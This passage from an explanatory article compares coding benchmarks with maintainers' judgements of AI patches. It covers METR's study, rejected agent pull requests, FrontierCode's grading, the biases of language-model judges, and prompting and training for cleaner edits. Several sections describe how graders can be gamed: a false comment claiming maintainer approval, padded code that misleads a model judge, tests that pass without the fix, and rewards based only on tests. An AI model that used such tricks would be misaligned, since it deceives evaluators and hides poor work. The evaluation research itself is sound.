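| All three | 4 | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |

All three projects have a gap, but in scikit-learn it appears to be shrinking. If the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release, the yearly change falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a flat line fitted the merge rates slightly better than a rising one (an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129) and concluded that models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five models with wide error margins can't support that conclusion, because a slow rise and no rise would look almost the same in such data. The maintainers also saw better code quality in the newest model.

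METR cautions that its study doesn't show that agents are unable to meet maintainers' standards, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

The larger limitation now is that the study's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its shorter research updates, had no follow-up with newer models as of mid-November 2026. FrontierCode, a benchmark from June 2026, tests newer models against criteria that maintainers wrote, but its scores aren't comparable with METR's. Goel and colleagues' results show that newer models pass SWE-bench's tests more often, but it is unknown how many of their passing patches a maintainer would accept.

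### How reliable is a maintainer's decision?

The maintainers would have sent back almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. This may be partly because reviewers disagree. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch to the Qt software framework that one reviewer approved with a +2. Another then blocked it with a −2 because they wanted it to cover more. The two sides discussed it for five days without agreeing.

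The 32% may not all reflect this kind of disagreement. Standards may have risen since the projects merged the patches, and the reviewers judged old issues without the usual automatic checks. METR gave each patch to only one maintainer, so its data can't separate these causes. For the same reason, the large gap for pytest could come from a stricter project or one stricter reviewer. A second, independent review of the same patches would help distinguish these explanations.

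The gap remains even when nearly acceptable patches count as successes, so fussiness about final details doesn't explain it. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and about 85% of the human patches scored at least 80 out of 100. When METR counted every patch that reached that mark as a success, the models' normalised scores were still about half their test scores.

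The baseline is also imprecise. It rests on 32 acceptances out of 47, which is consistent with a true rate of about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. If the true rate were 54%, the models' average normalised score would rise to 42% and the gap would shrink to about 15 points. At 80%, the gap would be about 29 points. The gap is large in both cases, but the baseline is too imprecise to justify the decimal place in "24.2".

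Dividing by the baseline corrects for good patches that reviewers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept. Suppose the maintainers accept 68% of good patches and also 10% of bad ones. If they accept 40% of the AI patches overall, the share that is good is:

```text
(0.40 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.52
```

METR's method gives 0.40 / 0.68 = 0.59, which would be slightly too high. Nobody has measured how often these maintainers accept bad patches, so the size of this error is unknown.

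### Why live projects reject agents' pull requests

METR's reviewers read every patch they were given and had to explain each rejection, but maintainers of live projects often close a pull request without reading it or explaining why. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined 654 rejected pull requests from AIDev, a large collection of agents' work on GitHub, with 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. In 67.9% of cases, nobody had explained the rejection.

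Two other studies drew on the same collection. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers 306 rejected bug fixes, and *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 600 rejected pull requests of all kinds. The table leaves out some smaller categories and groups the rest under common headings, so the matches are approximate.

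| Rejected pull requests | No reason given | Inactive or never reviewed | Duplicate, replaced or outdated | Wrong, incomplete or failing code | Poor design, too complex or too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues: 545 by agents | 69.0% | 7.5% | 9.9% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Nakashima and colleagues: 109 by people | 62.4% | 2.8% | 21.1% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues: 306 by agents | 49.3% | 17.3% | 8.8% | 13.4% | no category |
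| Ehsani and colleagues: 600 by agents | no category | 38.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% | no category |

Sloppy code would mostly be counted in the last column, which is nearly empty. That is weak evidence that agents' code was tidy, because two of the three studies had no category for poor design, and maintainers may have closed some pull requests for poor quality without saying so. The figures for faulty code also depend on the method. Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the discussion, while Ehsani and colleagues also counted failed automatic checks, which probably explains much of the difference between 1.1% and 22.2%.

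Pull requests closed for inactivity often fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without a response, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of its rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. Other pull requests were never meant to be merged, including one whose author only wanted to see how Copilot would handle the task.

Nakashima and colleagues found seven reasons for rejection that applied only to agents' pull requests. One was excessive size, which accounted for eight cases. But their sample contained five times as many pull requests from agents as from people. If maintainers rejected both for size at the same rate, a sample of 109 human pull requests would still contain no such case about one time in five.

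Other researchers tried to separate rejections caused by the agent from those caused by circumstances. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, attributed 35.7% of 353 rejections to the agent, because checks failed or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% came from matters such as duplication and inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of comparable human ones, but only 4 of the 92 rejections were for technical faults. The two people who classified those rejections agreed on 68.5% of them, so the reasons for rejection are a noisy measure too.

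Even when maintainers call a pull request slop, they seldom point to particular faults in the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* covers 1,786 that maintainers had labelled or renamed in this way. The researchers recorded the maintainers' reasons, sometimes several for one pull request. These are some of them:

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
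| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 |
| Unreasonable size | 37 |
| Poor code or tests | 36 |

Maintainers could reject a clean patch because their project bans AI contributions or because someone thought the patch looked AI-generated. Two projects, `transformers` and `click`, account for 42% of the cases, so the counts partly reflect how those two teams work.

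### What a merge proves

A merge is also weak evidence of quality, because many pull requests get little review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review, although a maintainer may have read some of them without commenting. Reviewers also help fix some of the work before it is merged. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of merged agent pull requests needed a reviewer's feedback or direct edits, commonly to add missing tests or follow the project's conventions.

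Flaws that a simple tool can detect don't necessarily prevent a merge. According to *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of agents' refactorings. Many of these introduced new warnings from the style checker Pylint, often while removing old ones.

Projects may not even check that a change does what it is meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 merged patches that agents wrote to make programs faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Of the 28 patches whose tests could be assessed, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests couldn't have shown whether the patch worked.

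Some problems appear only after a patch is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. The same agent wrote about 70% of those fixes. At the time of merging, the pull requests that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest.

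## How can a benchmark reward changes worth merging?

A benchmark can have maintainers write down what they would check in a review, then grade each patch against that list as well as with tests. FrontierCode, which the coding-agent company Cognition released in June 2026, works this way. It can penalise bad design even in code that works, and the best model scored only 45.5% on the October 2026 version. But a language model applies some of the criteria, and experiments show that irrelevant details can change the grades such models give.

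### Tasks from maintainers

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, and each task took over 40 hours, including several rounds of revision with Cognition's researchers.

SWE-bench takes each task from a single merged pull request. FrontierCode's maintainers chose theirs by hand, from chains of several pull requests or from free-form requests. FrontierCode gives the agent a short description, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's rules for tests, formatting and style. The agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would. The patches are smaller than those in DeepSWE, but the tasks are harder for agents because a patch can fail for reasons other than wrong behaviour.

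### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The criteria cover six qualities: correct behaviour, no damage to existing features, mechanical cleanliness (building without errors and passing style checks), useful tests, limited scope and good code.

| Quality | Method | A patch meets the criterion if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Add hidden tests to the project and run them | All the tests pass |
| Correct behaviour on complex tasks | Have a model adapt the tests or the program to fit the agent's solution, then run the tests | The adapted tests pass |
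| No damage, mechanical cleanliness | Run a command, such as the build or the style checker | The command reports no error |
| Useful tests | Run the agent's own tests on the unfixed code | The tests fail |
| Limited scope | Check which files changed, how much and sometimes where | The patch stays within the limits |
| Good code | Have a model read the patch with a written criterion | The model's score reaches a threshold |

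Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code exposes tests that would pass with or without the fix. Suppose an agent fixes the empty-list bug in `mean` and submits one of these:

```python
def test_empty():
    assert mean([]) == 0.0

def test_result_type():
    assert isinstance(mean([2]), float)
```

The first test fails on the old code, because `mean([])` crashes there. The second passes with or without the fix, so it doesn't show that the fix works, and the criterion would reject it. Real patches often have this fault, as *Merged, Not Measured* found for agents' performance patches.

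However, the check doesn't show why a test failed. If a test file imports a helper function that the patch created, every test in the file fails on the old code, even one that verifies nothing.

Scope checks set a limit on over-editing in advance. A maintainer can list the files that a patch may change, must not change or must delete, and can cap the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files. A model can also check that the changes stay within a particular place, such as one function. For the empty-list bug, a cap of ten net lines would accept the two-line guard and reject the sloppy patch.

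With a cap, the maintainer only has to decide how long a patch can be, without finding the shortest possible one. But the cap has to allow every reasonable solution, so an eight-line fix would pass here even though two lines are enough.

Some tests reject correct code over details such as a function's name, as the `get_annotation` tests in SWE-bench do. Cognition's tool, mutagent, addresses this by having a language model change such details in the tests, or in the program, to match the agent's choices. The tests then run as usual, and their results still determine whether a patch passes. However, if the model also relaxed an expected value, a wrong patch could pass.

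Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests for anything a program can check reliably. They use a model to judge qualities such as readability, idiomatic style and consistency with the project's preferred design.

### Blockers and the score

Each criterion is either a blocker, which a patch must meet to receive any score, or a non-blocker, which only affects how high the score is. Correctness is a blocker, and a maintainer can also make speed or scope a blocker. Criteria such as code style and readability are usually non-blockers.

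```text
If the patch meets every blocker:
    score = weight of the criteria it meets / weight of all criteria

Otherwise:
    score = 0
```

The criteria and two patches below are invented examples for the empty-list bug. Both patches add the same guard to `mean` and the same test, but the second also tidies an unrelated file.

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
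| Hidden tests pass | Yes | 30 | Met | Met |
| Build, style checks and old tests pass | Yes | 20 | Met | Met |
| The new test fails on the old code | Yes | 15 | Met | Met |
| Only `stats.py` and its test file change | Yes | 10 | Met | Missed |
| The guard matches those in similar functions | No | 15 | Met | Met |
| The documentation mentions the new result | No | 10 | Missed | Missed |
| **Score** | | **100** | **90%** | **0%** |

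Without the blocker rule, the second patch would score 80%. Under the rule, tidy formatting can't offset broken behaviour, as it could in a plain average. But a patch that needs one small correction gets zero, the same score as a patch that does nothing useful.

The average score also combines how often a model passes with how good its passing patches are. A model scores 36% if it meets every blocker in 40% of its attempts and averages 90% on those. It would get the same score by meeting every blocker in 45% of its attempts and averaging 80% on those. Cognition therefore also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocker.

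### A patch that works but has a brittle design

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` and always prints to standard error, then use it for every warning in the project.

Some warnings run over several lines, and one blocker concerns how the patch prints those. The maintainer wants every line to go through the new function, as in this example with invented messages:

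```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This schema has no identifier\n"
              << "Links to it may stop working\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This schema has no identifier\n";
std::cerr << "Links to it may stop working\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the same place, so they get the same result on any test of the program's output. But the second works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` writes to `std::cerr`. If a maintainer later sends warnings to a log file, the first version's message will go there, while the second's will still appear on the user's screen. The maintainer would then have to find every such line, which a shared function is supposed to make unnecessary.

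The patch scores zero for this, which seems harsh because a reviewer could point out the problem in one sentence and the agent could probably fix it in a minute. Agents in FrontierCode get no review comments, though, as in METR's study of maintainers' decisions.

### Why the scores don't form one series

Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort, averaged the five runs and reported the level with the best average. Since then, Cognition has released versions 1.1 and 2.0. These are the main scores for Claude models, along with GPT-6 Astra's score on the latest version:

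| Reported in 2026 | Version and tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 1.0 Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks | Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 8 June | 1.0 Main, the 100 hardest | Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 8 June | 1.0 Extended, all 150 | Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 9 June | 1.0 Diamond | Fable 5 | 29.3% |
| 8 July | 1.1 Main | Opus 4.8 | 46.5% |
| 27 October | 1.1 Main | Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 27 October | 2.0 | Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
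| 27 October | 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |

Most of the fourfold rise from 13.4% to 54.6% in under five months comes from changes in the benchmark. For Opus 4.8, switching from the 50 hardest tasks to the 100 hardest adds 20.9 points. Switching from version 1.0 to version 1.1 adds another 12.2, based on the version 1.1 score that *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports for the model. Only the remaining 8.1 points come from comparing two models on the same version and subset.

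The June scores also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. They imply that Opus 4.8 averaged about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, 55% on the middle 50 and 13% on the hardest 50, assuming it did best at the same effort level on all three subsets.

Models improved quickly on the hardest tasks. One day after Cognition published its Diamond scores, Anthropic's result for Fable 5 more than doubled the best of them, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. Vellum lists GPT-5.5 at 5.7%, while Cognition's post lists it at 6.3%, so a half-point difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

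Cognition designed version 2.0 of its FrontierCode benchmark to be harder than version 1.1. According to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the new version's tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines.

The extra blockers alone could lower scores considerably. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of meeting any one blocker, independently of the others. It would pass 48% of tasks with seven blockers, but only 35% of tasks with ten.

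Some criteria in version 2.0 test whether an agent meets unstated requirements that it should infer, which Cognition calls thoroughness. If a request describes a bug in one function and a related function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. For example, if a request reports that `mean` crashes on an empty list and `median` does too, a patch that fixes only `mean` could fail.

Rewarding thoroughness conflicts with the scope checks. One developer would be glad that the agent fixed `median` too, while another would see an edit that nobody requested. Test results don't show which view is right, so the maintainer who writes the task has to decide whether the extra fix is acceptable.

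The new version separates models much more clearly than the old one:

| Model | Version 1.1 Main | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
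| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models is 10.7 points on version 1.1 and 27.8 points on version 2.0. The table dates from the October launch, so it leaves out models released since.

### Can outsiders trust the ranking?

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and ranks its own models against competitors'. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the model by reporting that it scored within one point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a 64% lower cost. Pan, Baronio and colleagues also write that the company has been refining principles for good software engineering in FrontierCode and in training its earlier model, SWE-1.7. A model trained this way might do well because it has learned Cognition's idea of good code, which other developers may not share.

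The scores show little sign of such an advantage. SWE-2 was 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 and 18.9 points behind on version 2.0. Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained SWE-2, fell by about as much, so the wider gap is weak evidence that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the older version. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1, 6.2 on version 2.0, and 4.5 to 5.8 on the three other benchmarks in the SWE-2 announcement, so the training seems to have helped about equally on all of them. Cognition also published the October table, in which its own model drops from third place to sixth.

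Cognition keeps the tasks private so that the solutions don't end up in models' training data, as some of SWE-bench Verified's did. This also prevents outsiders from reading the criteria or regrading the patches. Other developers can have their models evaluated, but independent checks are scarce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes the scores on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not a replication.

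Some models run in Claude Code or Codex and others in mini-SWE-agent or Devin, so a score reflects both the model and its tools. In version 1.1, a run scores zero if Cognition flags it for unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution.

Reporting only the best effort level slightly favours models that have more levels. If a model has four levels with the same true score, and chance typically moves each average by about one point, the best of the four will look about one point better than the model really is. In streamer45's Hacker News thread about the launch, critics questioned whether the benchmark's design biased the ranking and whether its sample was large enough. A commenter with access to Cognition's internal charts replied that they showed no meaningful bias, but agreed that the sample could have been larger. Others can't check those charts unless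 Cognition publishes them.

FrontierCode's launch post is also unclear about one of the benchmark's main accuracy claims. In one place, it says that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, meaning that it accepts fewer wrong patches. In another, it says that FrontierCode has 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, which would also include rejected correct patches.

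The two claims can differ a lot. Suppose a benchmark wrongly accepts 20 patches and wrongly rejects another 20. Cutting the wrong acceptances by 81% leaves about 4, but if the wrong rejections stay at 20, total errors fall by only about 40%. This matters for FrontierCode because adding blockers is an easy way to reduce wrong acceptances but can also increase wrong rejections.

Each task's criteria reflect the tastes of particular maintainers, and another maintainer of the same project might not reject a patch over the `LOG_WARNING()` pattern. Such disagreement may also be why the maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches that their own projects had merged.

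FrontierCode may be stricter than the projects themselves. Its reference solution differs from the project's original pull request in 60% of version 1.0 tasks and 80% of version 2.0 tasks. Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the original had missed, including one security vulnerability. The launch post gives no score for human contributors working from the same short descriptions, so it's hard to tell how far 45.5% is below what a competent person would score. Grading patches by the success of later changes, as CodeThread does, would depend less on taste, but it wouldn't show whether a maintainer would accept the patch.

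### How reliable is a language model as a judge?

FrontierCode's quality criteria are only as reliable as the model that applies them. Most experiments on model judges test the simpler skill of telling correct code from incorrect code, because researchers can check those judgments against a known answer. Judges make systematic mistakes even on this simpler task.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested how much a prompt's wording affects judges' accuracy. The judges saw pairs of solutions, one good and one bad, for writing code, repairing code and writing tests. The solutions stayed the same while the researchers added one of twelve cues to the prompt, such as a model's name or an appeal to authority. Cues that favoured the good solution often raised a judge's accuracy, while cues that favoured the bad one could lower it sharply. For a judge based on a GPT model, a distraction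 in the prompt had the largest effect, cutting accuracy on the test-writing pairs from 77.46% to 62.51%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

The order of the solutions can also affect a judge's accuracy. A judge that always picks the first solution would be 100% accurate if the good solution came first in every pair, and 0% accurate if it came second. Zhao and colleagues recommend showing each pair in both orders, which would expose this judge because it would pick a different solution each time the order was swapped. Swapping wouldn't make the judge any better, since its accuracy over both orders would be 50%, the same as guessing.

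Some judges don't reliably give a usable verdict. A small Qwen model specialised in code gave one for about 99% of the pairs, but a general-purpose Qwen model did so for only about 44%, often writing until it ran out of space. Larger models are less likely to have this problem, so it is mainly a reason not to choose a judge on price alone.

Cues inside the code can mislead a judge too. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that variable names, comments and claims of authority influenced judges' decisions about correctness. In one example, a judge rejected a faulty program but accepted it after the researchers added a claim of authority. The biases persisted when the researchers tried to reduce them.

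FrontierCode's quality criteria apply to one patch at a time, so the order of two solutions can't affect them. Comments can, because they are part of the patch. An agent might write something like this above its code:

```python
# Follows the approach agreed with the core maintainers
```

The comment may be false and doesn't affect what the program does, but the judge has to decide whether to rely on it. Zhao and colleagues also cite research by Moon et al. in which adding redundant code misled judges. A judge with that weakness would measure sloppiness poorly, because padding a patch could raise its grade.

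Judges can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. When they asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether each solution met the written requirement, the models often rejected correct code.

The researchers tried three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for a reason, and the third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected version. The more detailed prompts led to more mistakes. The wording of the third prompt may have contributed, because it requested an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which could suggest to a model that something was wrong.

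These were small functions, and some of the models are now old, so the error rates may not apply to a current model grading a real patch. But even a small tendency to reject good code would matter in FrontierCode when a model grades a blocker. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of good patches on each of four blockers, and the errors are independent, about 19% of good patches will score zero. The same error on a non-blocker with a weight of 5 would lower a patch's score by only 5 points.

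Jin and Chen propose a filter to catch unjustified rejections. It runs the benchmark's tests, plus extra tests based on the requirement, on both the original code and the judge's suggested fix. If the original fails a test that the fix passes, the rejection was justified. The filter can't help with complaints about design, such as the one about `LOG_WARNING()`, where the original and the fix behave identically.

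How well judges agree with people depends on the model and the task. In the research that Zhao and colleagues review, Crupi et al. found that large commercial models such as GPT-4-turbo were the most reliable, while smaller models often accepted incorrect code. Wang et al. found that judges' scores correlated fairly well with human scores in code translation, generation and summarisation, though there were notable disagreements that varied by task. None of these tasks is the same as judging whether a patch will be easy to maintain. FrontierCode's launch post doesn't report how often its judge and a maintainer agree on a quality criterion, which would be the most useful figure for assessing this part of the method.

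### What specific criteria improve

Asked to rate the sloppy `mean` from 1 to 10, a model might answer 5 on one run and 7 on the next. Nobody could say which answer was wrong, because the question doesn't define what a 5 is. A maintainer could ask these questions instead:

- Does every new function have a caller?
- Does bad data still cause an error?
- Does the patch keep the existing call to `sum`?

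The sloppy patch fails all three questions and the clean patch passes them. A person can check each answer by looking at a particular line, so if the judge gets one wrong, the maintainer can see which question to reword.

Specific criteria also mean the judge model doesn't have to weigh problems against each other. With a single rating, it has to weigh an unused helper against a hidden error, for example, and may do so differently for each patch. In FrontierCode, the maintainer sets the weights once and they apply to every patch.

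Separate criteria are also easier to test before use. For each FrontierCode task, the author first tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check that it passes too. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality, meant to score between 0% and 100%, and checks whether the scores reflect the differences. A maintainer could test a 1-to-10 rating with the same four solutions, but if the ratings were in the wrong order, there would be no individual criterion to correct.

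Some of the noise remains because the judge still gives each quality criterion a score that has to reach a threshold, so a borderline patch may pass on one run and fail on the next. The criteria also cover only the faults their author thought of. If none of them mentions unused functions, the sloppy patch loses no points for `_is_number`. Sebastian finds rubrics interesting but considers them far from a solution to sloppy code.

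The size of the improvement is also unknown, because Lu and colleagues didn't compare their criteria with a single rating of the same patches. Researchers could run that comparison on patches that maintainers have already judged, such as those in METR's study. One model would grade each patch twice, once with a single rating and once with specific criteria. The better method would be the one that matched the maintainers' decisions more often.

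## Can prompting or training make models write cleaner code?

Prompting and training can both make models write cleaner code, by most of the measures researchers have tried. GPT 5.5's structural erosion on SlopCodeBench fell by more than half when the prompt listed sloppy habits to avoid, and adding one clause to the prompt cut unneeded edits by a third across 50 model settings. Training can also teach a model to make small repairs without hurting its general coding skill. But agents told to avoid sloppy habits solved fewer tasks, and some gains disappeared when researchers measured the code differently.

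### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives to their main prompt, which told agents only to meet the specification. The anti-slop prompt asked for clean code with no giant functions and listed habits to avoid, such as unusual defensive checks, variables used only once, trivial wrappers and heavy nesting. The plan-first prompt told agents to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. It repeated most of the anti-slop list, so it didn't test planning alone.

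| Model | Prompt | Strict | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Main | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Main | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
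| GPT 5.5 | Main | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

With the anti-slop prompt, code from GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the average human project (0.34) and was only slightly more verbose (the human average is 0.19). Some of the improvement in verbosity would be expected from any model that follows instructions, because the prompt named several habits that the score counts.

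GPT 5.5 solved 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, down from 29. Each model ran only once with each prompt, so chance may explain some of the loss, and the strict rate magnifies early mistakes. But the core rate also fell for all three models. The plan-first prompt raised the core rate slightly and lowered the strict rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The two prompts increased the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

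Agents started with cleaner code under both prompts, but the code usually got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. At that rate, GPT 5.5's 11-point improvement in verbosity would be gone after eight or nine checkpoints, although code written with the main prompt would also have got worse by then. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with cleaner code than it started with.

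A more general request for quality can fail. *Beyond Passing Tests* tried one on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, with short programming tasks. With a single call to the model, the request increased maintainability warnings by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines. The baseline prompt already included each benchmark's own requirement, such as a limit on function length, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding a further instruction. The anti-slop prompt may have done better because it named particular habits, or because the measures used to evaluate it count some of those habits.

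The same review found that a simpler method often worked as well or better. The method generates four solutions, discards those that fail the visible tests and keeps the one with the fewest analyser warnings. The review compared it with quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a separate reviewer and retrieved examples, each also given four calls. On measures that the selection step didn't use, it matched or beat each of these five alternatives in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Four calls cost far more than a longer prompt, so the method suits short functions better than agent sessions that cost several dollars.

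### Asking for smaller edits

Asking a model to leave working code alone has fewer drawbacks. In their experiment with planted bugs, Zhu and colleagues ended the basic prompt with "Fix and complete my function" and added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" in the alternative version. Across the 50 settings, the added clause reduced the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and the added cognitive complexity by 26.6%. The pass rate rose by 2.3 points and improved in 40 of the 50 settings.

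| Model | Excess, basic request | Excess, with clause | Solved, basic request | Solved, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 High | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |

Models that rewrote the most usually improved the most. Pass rates probably rose because a model that rewrites fewer lines has fewer chances to introduce a mistake, though the study doesn't test this. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess rewriting that Claude Opus 4.7 had without it, so prompting doesn't remove the differences between models.

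The researchers also tested other prompt wordings on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Its excess was 0.123 with the basic request, 0.074 with the clause, 0.035 when asked for the smallest possible patch and 0.024 when limited to three changed lines. The limit worked well because no planted bug needed more than two lines. In a real project, nobody knows the right limit until someone has found the bug.

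### What a test-only reward leaves out

A prompt has to be repeated in every session, whereas training changes what the model does by default. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For coding agents, the score often depends on tests alone. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses a typical rule that gives a patch a score of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

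Under that rule, the clean and sloppy fixes for `mean` earn the same reward. A common training method subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts from each attempt's reward. Training then makes similar attempts more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table compares the test-only rule with an invented rule that also deducts 0.01 from a passing patch's reward for each changed line. The clean patch changes 2 lines and the sloppy one changes 14.

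| Four attempts | Patch | Tests only | Tests and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean, one sloppy, two failing | Clean | +0.50 | +0.52 |
| | Sloppy | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| Two clean, two sloppy | Clean | 0 | +0.06 |
| | Sloppy | 0 | −0.06 |

When half the attempts fail, training reinforces the sloppy patch even with the size penalty, because the patch scores much higher than a failure. The penalty begins to discourage sloppy patches only when most attempts pass. If the reward comes from tests alone, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes.

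Rewarding models only for passing tests might even encourage extra code. A guard against a strange input earns a reward if a hidden test uses that input, and brings no penalty if no test does. Over many tasks, training could therefore favour guarding against everything. This is a hypothesis, which could be tested by training a model on tests alone and counting the unneeded guards in its code before and after.

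Reinforcement learning may make models long-winded. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites research showing that one popular training method, GRPO, artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. But the review found no study that measured whether this makes the code longer.

### Training for small repairs

Zhu and colleagues added edit size to the reward. They took programming problems from the DeepCoder collection, planted one to ten bugs in each solution and kept the programs that failed their tests. This gave them 4,141 training examples for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They tested the model on 400 programs, once with the kinds of bug used in training and once with 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`.

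The reward for each repair was:

```text
If the repair passes the tests:
    reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

Otherwise:
    reward = −0.2
```

A perfect minimal repair scores 0.1. The rewritten `mean` from the earlier planted-bug example, with an excess of 0.71, would score −0.61 even though it works. Any working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a broken one. This rule makes more sense in training, where the aim is to steer the model towards small repairs that pass, than it would for judging a colleague's work.

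The researchers compared this approach with three others. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the reference repairs. Filtered fine-tuning used the smallest of the model's own working repairs instead. Preference training taught the model to favour the smaller of two working repairs.

| Training method | Solved, familiar bugs | Solved, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Added complexity, new bugs | General coding score |
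|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 0.006 | 17.7% |
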